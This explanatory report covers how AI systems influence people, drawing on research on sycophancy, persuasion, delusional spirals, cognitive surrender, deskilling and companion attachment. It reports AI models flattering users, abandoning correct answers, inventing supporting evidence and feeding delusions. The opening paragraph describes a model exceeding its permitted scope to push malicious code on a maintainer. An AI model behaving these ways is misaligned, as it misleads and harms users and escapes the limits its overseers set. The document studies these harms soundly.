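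The assistant in this experiment also only answered questions. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, may try to influence a person who stands between them and their goal. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went outside its permitted scope and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The share of the population exposed is irrelevant in a case like this, where the model targeted one person who had the power to accept the code.

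Companion chatbots are another gap in the evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. In the field experiment, people who already trusted the service moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021. This difference could be due to chance, and a helpful assistant is very different from a companion that someone has confided in every night for a year.

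The most common case may be a person asking for advice. She raises the subject herself and wants an answer, so nobody has to find a way to introduce it. Such requests are still rare in politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude asked for a voting recommendation. Questions about money and work are more common, and made up 4.5% of conversations on the researchers' own service.

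A smaller test within the same project comes closer to this situation. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, and secretly told it to give some of them a favourable picture and the others a balanced one. Participants asked about the subject rather than debating it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

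Advice on personal decisions may be even more sensitive, because the stakes are the user's own and no opposing party is there to point out any slant. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 233 participants on such decisions, including purchases and how to handle personal conflicts, and concludes that people are susceptible. The experiment was much smaller than the political studies, and personal decisions are the area with the least evidence.

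## Sycophancy: models that confirm what users already believe

In sycophancy, the user supplies the conclusion that the model supports, whereas in the persuasion experiments researchers chose it and told the model to argue for it. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes someone who asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on the forum Reddit was that the lack of bins is deliberate, because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o took the person's side, praising the intention to clean up as "commendable" and calling the lack of bins unfortunate.

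Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants for sycophancy. They asked factual questions and replied to the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Models that could correctly identify John Donne as the author of a famous poem would still discuss it as Sylvia Plath's if the user attributed it to her.

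The behaviour persists in newer models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at successive stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with further training did so at least some of the time. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

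It is harder to say how common sycophancy is overall. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five different ways of measuring it in the literature, and no research on whether people perceive the measured answers as sycophantic. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared as if they measured the same thing.

### How ratings come to reward agreement

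Sycophancy starts with the people who compare models' answers. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

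A rater may like an agreeable answer because it seems kinder. Or she may share the user's misconception, in which case the agreeable answer simply looks correct to her. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, discuss both explanations and then work out what happens to the preference in training. A 55% preference for agreement, as calculated earlier, becomes a bonus of about 0.2 points in the reward model. In an idealised version of the next step, training changes how often the chatbot gives each answer according to this rule:

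new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(β × score)

β stands for how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose a chatbot initially endorses some mistaken claim in 20% of its answers, and endorsing it always earns the extra 0.2 points. With the same mild preference among raters, the share rises to 23% when β is 1, 41% when it is 5, and 65% when it is 10.

The formula also implies that training can only amplify agreement that already occurs. If the chatbot almost never endorses the claim before training, a small bonus makes little difference. Its answers shift most on questions where they already vary.

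To measure how often real reward models give such a bonus, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a chatbot draft several answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest. Generating more drafts increased sycophancy on the questions with a bonus for agreement and reduced it on the others.

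So training on ratings corrects users' mistakes in most of these cases but makes matters worse in a large minority. Sharma and colleagues found similarly mixed results in 2023, with some forms of sycophancy increasing under stronger optimisation and others decreasing. Ratings are probably not the only cause. Some of the models in which Yao and colleagues found capitulation seem to have learned only to imitate example answers, without any training on preferences. They may have picked up the habit from examples that contain many polite apologies.

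### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

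Unlike a hired rater, a user who judges an answer with a click has their own belief at stake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophancy, because people tend to reward answers that match their own views, but they haven't tested the idea. The GPT-4o case fits it, but OpenAI changed too many things at once for the case to count as a test.

Before the release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, which covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process did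 not include a test for it. It released the update because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking a launch over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when quantitative results were good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates.

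### Experiments on flattering advice

OpenAI's account shows that users liked the model, but not how it affected them. The best evidence on such effects comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the term "social sycophancy" for answers that affirm the user's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim. Such an answer can contradict what the user wrote, as when someone confesses to doing something wrong and the chatbot assures him that he did what was right for him.

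The researchers first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 models, including GPT-5, between March and August 2025. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. Because the test included only posts with that verdict, any mistake a model made counted as siding with the writer, so the figure may partly reflect ordinary errors. But in a separate set of requests for advice, the models also endorsed people's actions far more often than human advisers, who endorsed them in 39% of cases.

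Two randomised experiments then tested the effects. In the first, 804 people each read one of four such conflicts, imagined themselves as the writer and read an AI answer that either took the writer's side or found the writer at fault. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat each person's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows how people with the agreeing model differed from those with the disagreeing one.

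| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (7-point scale) | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (7-point scale) | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

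The effects held across personality types and attitudes to AI. Cheng and colleagues also looked at why people became less willing to make amends. The agreeing model's answers mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often.

The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral condition. The comparison model was instructed to find the user unjustified, not to weigh both sides. Some of the one-point difference in the second experiment may therefore come from the critical model making people less sure of themselves, and the data can't show how much. People also, unsurprisingly, preferred to go back to a chatbot that approved of them rather than one that called their conduct unacceptable, but they might have liked a balanced adviser just as much.

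The second experiment also did not determine who was right. The researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment does show that the model's stance changed how people judged themselves, even though the researchers had assigned it at random and it therefore carried no information about the conflict. In the terms of El-Sayed and colleagues, that looks like a process harm whether or not the resulting belief was true. We don't know how participants went on to behave towards the other person, since the researchers asked only about intentions, straight after the chat. The work has since appeared in *Science* with a third experiment, according to The Decoder.

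### What an agreement is worth

Agreement is pleasant, and that may be part of why it makes people more certain. But it would have the same effect on someone who reasoned perfectly from a wrong assumption about the chatbot. Suppose that a tenant thinks it 50% likely that her landlord has overcharged her. She asks a chatbot, and it agrees that he probably has. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, tells her how far to move:

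new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if she is right ÷ chance of agreement if she is wrong)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A decent human adviser might agree with her 80% of the time if she were right and 40% of the time if she were wrong, which gives a ratio of 2. If she treats the chatbot as that sort of adviser, its first agreement moves her from even odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. After four more agreements, the odds are 32 to 1 and she is 97% sure.

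Now suppose the chatbot agrees with everyone. It will agree whether she is right or wrong, so the true likelihood ratio is 1, and after five agreements she should still be only 50% sure. Her landlord, who started equally unsure, can put his side to the same chatbot and become 97% sure that he charged the correct rent.

The tenant's arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong to use 2 and to count five answers from one model as if they came from five independent advisers. People seem to make the first mistake in practice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study described the agreeing model as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one.

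### Delusional spirals

In a few cases the process seems to go much further. In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut off his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts his case and reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 like it.

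Chandra and colleagues ask whether such a spiral requires any irrationality on the user's part. They simulate a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question and applies Bayes' rule perfectly. In each round she voices an opinion, and she is more likely to voice the one she currently favours. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. Sometimes it reports one of them at random. Otherwise it gives whatever reply will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. She treats every reply as an honest report with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so twelve more replies for a view than against it are enough to raise her confidence in it from 50% to over 99%.

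An early run of replies supporting one view makes the simulated user more likely to voice it again, which brings more support for it, even though the chatbot isn't designed to steer her toward any particular view. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an honest chatbot. It was significantly more common when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when every reply was. They cite measurements that put the rate of sycophancy in leading 2025 models at 50–70%. A chatbot that invented evidence regardless of the user's opinion did less damage than one that invented evidence to match it.

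They then tested two remedies within the simulation. The first limited the chatbot to true evidence but let it choose which evidence to report. Spirals became rarer but still occurred, because selected true evidence was enough to cause them. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues restricted GPT-4o to accurate claims, it misled people about conspiracy theories in much the same way.

The second remedy was to tell the user about sycophancy. She then knew exactly how the chatbot chose its replies, but had to estimate from the conversation how often it flattered her. This protected her a good deal, especially from a chatbot that agreed with everything, which she could easily spot and learned to ignore. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an honest chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot that presented only true evidence left this informed user worse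 off than one that made things up, because its selectiveness was harder to detect.

So knowing about sycophancy helps, but only partly. Real cases are consistent with this. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but both kept spiralling.

Chandra and colleagues present their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist sycophancy. That seems right about people's reasoning but not their circumstances, because the simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot, whereas most people have friends who would dispute a delusion such as being trapped in a false universe. The model may therefore best describe isolated users, and it would explain why cutting off one's family makes the problem worse.

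### The chat logs

Real logs of such conversations are hard to get. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5. The researchers drew up 28 categories of behaviour and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, label every message. On a sample they checked by hand, its labels matched the majority human label 78% of the time.

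About half the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and a similar number discussed whether the chatbot was sentient. Of the users' messages, 15.5% were labelled delusional. Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages by one count in the paper and more than 80% by another. Both figures include "reflective summaries", in which the chatbot restates what the user has written, as a good therapist also does. It is more telling that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot told a user that his insight was the kind that turns into intellectual property worth billions.

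Moore and colleagues studied 19 users and often saw a chatbot restate a user's idea, extend it a little and then call it unique and important. In some cases the chatbot explained away evidence against the idea. One of the users died by suicide.

Nobody can tell from the logs how common any of this is. Participants had come forward because they believed that a chatbot had harmed them, many belonged to a support group, and journalists had referred some of them. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. They had no comparison group, so the 37.5% might be unusual or might be typical of anyone who talks to GPT-4o about big ideas. The Human Line Project's 300 cases have no denominator either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people", but the 0.1% is an illustration, and nobody outside the companies has the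 data to measure the real figure.

It is also unclear whether flattery produced the delusions or whether people who were already becoming delusional drew more flattery from a model that tends to match its user. Moore and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and call for studies that follow people over time.

### Remedies in training

The obvious remedy for a reward model that favours agreement is to change the reward. Sharma and colleagues tried a simple version in 2023. Before the reward model scored the answers, they gave it a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers gave more truthful results with these scores than with the ordinary ones.

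A more direct method is to subtract points for agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman did this and got less sycophantic answers. Shapira's team calculates the smallest penalty that stops training from making a chatbot more sycophantic than it was before. In the earlier example, the penalty is 0.2 points, the same size as the bonus. It would hold the chatbot at its original 20% while preserving as much as possible of what else it learned from ratings. The team has proved this mathematically but has not yet trained a model with the penalty.

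The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so developers must be able to tell when that is. This is feasible for trivia but not for most disputes between flatmates. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that people often imply their views without stating them, and that a model can endorse a view through selective framing. A chatbot trained to avoid detectable agreement may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

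If developers penalise all agreement to reduce sycophancy, the chatbot will start to contradict people who are right. Suppose that it now agrees with 95% of users who are right and 60% of those who are wrong, and that a crude penalty lowers these figures to 70% and 44%. Sycophancy, as usually measured, falls by more than a quarter, and a test that includes only mistaken users would record this as a success. But the chatbot is still about 1.6 times as likely to agree with a user who is right as with one who is wrong, so its agreement is no better evidence that a user is right. Its disagreement becomes much weaker evidence that a user is wrong, because it was eight times as likely to disagree with a wrong user as with a right one before the penalty, and is only 1.9 times as likely afterwards.

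The same problem arises when users object to an answer. Sometimes the user is right and the model should back down. Ideally it would give up only its shaky answers, but most of the models in Yao and colleagues' study failed to distinguish these from solid ones. Yao and colleagues treat giving way to an objection and absorbing a suggestion as separate behaviours with different origins, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Gotta Catch them all*. They compared three proposed types of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure, and found that the types were hard to tell apart from the text of the answers but perfectly separable using the model's internal activity.

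Another option is to make chatbots less warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Moore and colleagues, found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. But Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object in *Situating Vulnerability* that a colder system is only "differently unsafe". Some isolated people benefit from a sympathetic chatbot, and someone whose distress comes from not being believed may get worse if the chatbot turns distant. They also argue that the harm comes from small affirmations adding up over the course of a relationship, and that a chatbot could do the same damage in neutral language.

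OpenAI's first response to the GPT-4o episode included a plan to let users choose from several personalities. This would suit people who dislike flattery, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' study gave higher ratings to the model that took their side, and they would presumably choose it from a menu too.

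## Dependence: delegated judgement and emotional attachment

People go back to a chatbot they like, usually without harm. A woman who asks one to translate a letter from a Portuguese hospital is relying on it, and a good translation helps her understand the letter better than she would have alone. Overreliance means following a fallible aid when it is wrong, as she would if the chatbot got the date of her appointment wrong and she missed it. Dependence means that she can no longer do without the aid, or suffers when she loses it. She may have forgotten the Portuguese she once knew, or she may feel bereft when the service is down.

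*Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of decisions made with AI advice, measures overreliance as the chance that people rely on the AI when it is incorrect, and underreliance as the chance that they reject it when it is correct. Telling people to trust AI less can also do harm, because someone who ignores a good translation ends up with a worse belief.

Useful reliance usually improves a person's beliefs. Overreliance lets in false beliefs one at a time, and it does less harm as the AI becomes more accurate. Dependence does slower damage that greater accuracy doesn't fix. The person loses the means of noticing false beliefs, either because she can no longer judge the AI's answers or because she has drifted away from people who might have corrected her. Some dependence is harmless, as when a short-sighted person depends completely on glasses to see more accurately.

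### How delegation turns into lost practice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) distinguishes cognitive offloading from cognitive surrender. In cognitive offloading, a person passes part of a problem to an aid but keeps reasoning about it, as an engineer does when she uses a calculator and then checks whether the total is plausible. In cognitive surrender, a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny.

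Offloading can turn into surrender through a series of sensible decisions. Suppose a junior accountant asks a chatbot about tax rules, and it is right 95% of the time. At first she looks up every answer in the official guidance, which takes ten minutes. She therefore spends 200 minutes checking for each mistake she catches, and after a few weeks she stops. For most questions, stopping is reasonable. But looking things up was also how she learned her way around the guidance. A year later, a check takes her half an hour and she may not recognise a mistake when she sees one, so checking is even less worthwhile. If her firm then promotes her to review other people's AI-assisted work, she will lack the main skill the job requires.

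Nobody seems to have followed the same people through this whole sequence. Existing experiments cover parts of it, starting with whether people check at all.

### Experiments on cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is five minutes, but the answer that comes to mind is 100.

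Each participant had seven puzzles to solve. Some worked alone, and others could consult GPT-4o within the survey whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to the others.

In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was correct and 80% of the time when it was wrong. That is 7% underreliance and 80% overreliance by the measures in *Does More Advice Help?*. The table shows the share of puzzles that people solved in each of the three experiments.

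| Experiment | Without AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Third, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

For the second experiment, the two AI columns cover only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, which makes the differences look larger. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

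The 80% figure probably overstates surrender. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure because it compares randomly assigned groups.

Rewards and feedback raised the rejection rate for wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Shaw and Nave conclude that motivation and error signals can partly restore scrutiny. But there is no sign in their table that people with rewards lost less from wrong advice, relative to what they could have done alone. People with rewards solved 64.2% of puzzles without AI, and wrong advice lowered this by about 19 points, compared with about 12 points for people without rewards. The comparison is rough because each person faced only one puzzle without AI in this experiment.

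Surrender can be reasonable, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. In the first experiment, access to the AI raised scores by 25 points when it was right and lowered them by 14 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way however accurate the AI was, they would score better with one that was right more than 36% of the time. This one was right about half the time, and the group with access scored about five points higher on average than the group without. With a chatbot that almost never fails such puzzles, deferring would be the best policy.

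The effect on confidence is harder to defend. Access to the AI raised participants' confidence from 65% to 77%, about twice the rise in their accuracy, and people who happened to get more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, people were about equally sure of their answers whether the AI had been right or wrong. Similarly, Marcoccia and colleagues found that people were reluctant to say "I don't know" after AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy. Relying on AI advice is safer for people who can tell when it is wrong, and most of these participants couldn't.

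People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow it in the first experiment, but not in the second.

Shaw told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the experiments demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but don't show how people use AI in ordinary life. Nobody's money or health depended on the widgets. On the other hand, participants had no reason to expect sabotage from a chatbot the researchers had supplied, and a user at home who has seen hundreds of correct answers may be even less suspicious.

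### Learning with an AI that gives answers

Deferring to AI on a single puzzle does no permanent harm, but the evidence on learning is more worrying. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, the pupils practised problems from their course and then took an exam without help.

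During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. Another also had "GPT Base", a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same underlying model. According to Knowledge at Wharton, GPT Tutor drew on input from teachers and gave pupils hints instead of the answer.

The trial's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base improved performance in practice by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had used only textbooks, though a teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought they were ahead. Bastani and colleagues write that these pupils had treated the chatbot as a "crutch".

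GPT Tutor removed nearly all of the harm. But the large improvement during practice did not carry over to the exam, so the hints seem to have preserved ordinary learning without improving it much.

Working professionals show a similar pattern. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a trial from Anthropic, studied 52 mostly junior software engineers learning Trio, an unfamiliar Python programming library. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz on the concepts they had just used.

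The AI group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, which Anthropic compares to nearly two letter grades. According to Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers, the difference was 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical engineer with AI did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the group without it. The AI group took about 19.5 minutes and the other group about 23, but this difference could be due to chance.

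The largest gap was in debugging, or finding faults in code. Programmers need this skill to supervise an AI that writes code, so using the assistant weakened people's ability to check its work. This result is the clearest experimental support for the middle of the accountant's story.

How engineers used the AI also seems to have mattered. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%. But the researchers did not assign these habits, and engineers who ask good conceptual questions might have scored well however they used the AI.

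A quiz taken a few minutes after one short task can't show what happens over a career. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke disputes the popular reading that the trial proves AI makes people "slower and dumber", and compares its design to that of *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 MIT study. The comparison is a little unfair to Shen and Tamkin, because they did measure a skill.

The MIT study recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity between brain regions and remembered less of what they had written. The paper's subtitle calls this an "accumulation of cognitive debt", and many news reports treated it as evidence of damage. But people who do less of a task will show less of the brain activity that goes with it, so weaker connectivity during the task does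 not by itself show damage. To test for lasting harm, researchers have to take the chatbot away and measure whether the effects remain. The study did so only in a final session, and the 18 people who returned for it were too few to support a claim about lasting harm.

### Losing a skill already learned

The pupils and the engineers had never acquired the skill, so they could not lose it. Researchers can use colonoscopy to test whether experts can lose a skill they already have. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

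A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, compared examinations before and after four Polish centres introduced such software. It counted only the 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

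If AI caused this drop, it reduced experienced specialists' success rate by about a fifth within three months. But the study was not randomised, so the season, the workload or the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians.

A larger trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

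| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was detectably worse after the software was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7%, with a margin of error from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian result is therefore hard to reconcile with a loss that large, but a smaller loss is still possible.

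The two studies also differ in ways that might explain the disagreement. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations while their centres were using AI routinely, whereas the Norwegians had gone back to working without it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from the software, but in the adjusted analysis they kept none of the gain, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Because they were inexperienced, they might also have improved over those months without any software, in which case a flat result could hide some learning they missed by using it.

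So far, there is good evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, at least over short periods. The evidence on whether it erodes an expert's existing skill consists of one worrying study and a larger, reassuring one. Both studies concern a tool that points at things on a screen, which is very different from a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

### Liking and wanting

People can also come to need a chatbot for company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most of these users had turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and few had used apps built for companionship.

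*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon et al., 2026) offers a reason why this comes so easily. Until recently, only people could hold a long, varied conversation, so humans learned to take fluent language as a sign of a mind. The paper compares the effect to seeing faces in clouds, and argues that knowing they are talking to a computer may not stop people from responding as if to a friend or a trusted expert. Flattery presumably makes this response more likely.

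The effects of such relationships are hard to measure because people choose how much to use a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, randomly assigned 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or in one of two voice styles, and about personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the trial did not randomly assign how long participants talked, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more.

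SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* which found that users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. Confiding in a machine may make people unhappy, but the correlation could also arise because unhappy people with nobody else to talk to have more to confide.

Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, avoided the problem by controlling how much relationship-seeking behaviour the chatbot showed, such as joking, claiming feelings, confiding in users and showing an interest in them. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, that goes with this behaviour. By adding or subtracting the pattern in measured amounts, they made five versions that ranged from cold and formal to intensely friendly. The researchers randomly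 assigned each of 2,028 adults to one version, to conversations about either personal matters or British politics, and to a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The trial relied on a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure something gives, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking version of the AI with those who had a relationship-avoiding one.

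| Outcome (0–100 scales) | Difference, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
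| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.9 |

People enjoyed the friendly versions less as the month went on, while they slowly warmed to the formal ones. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points a week overall, and faster with the friendly versions. Early excitement also fades in human friendships, but people usually come to feel better understood. Here, people felt less understood each week, and the decline was faster with the friendly versions.

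At the end, participants could take the time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. That was twice the rate in a separate group who had talked to it only once, a month earlier.

These changes are small. Engagement with the friendly versions fell by about three points out of 100 over the month. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the model, and mild sadness at such a loss is not a disorder. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. Some people would fall into that group through ordinary variation in their answers, so the comparison between versions is more informative. About one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a friendly version instead of a formal one, and for every 11 when the friendly version also discussed personal matters.

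A review of 12 studies, reported by Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the research hasn't shown true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The term "dependence" may fit some users but be too strong for most.

Attachment peaked with the moderately friendly version and fell with the most intense one, which people seem to have found off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to the version that produced the most attachment.

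### How attachment affects what people believe

A month of friendly conversation with the AI had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health. People felt slightly better just after talking to the friendly versions, but that effect faded. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect that direct harm is a less likely explanation than displacement, in which time with the AI replaces something better.

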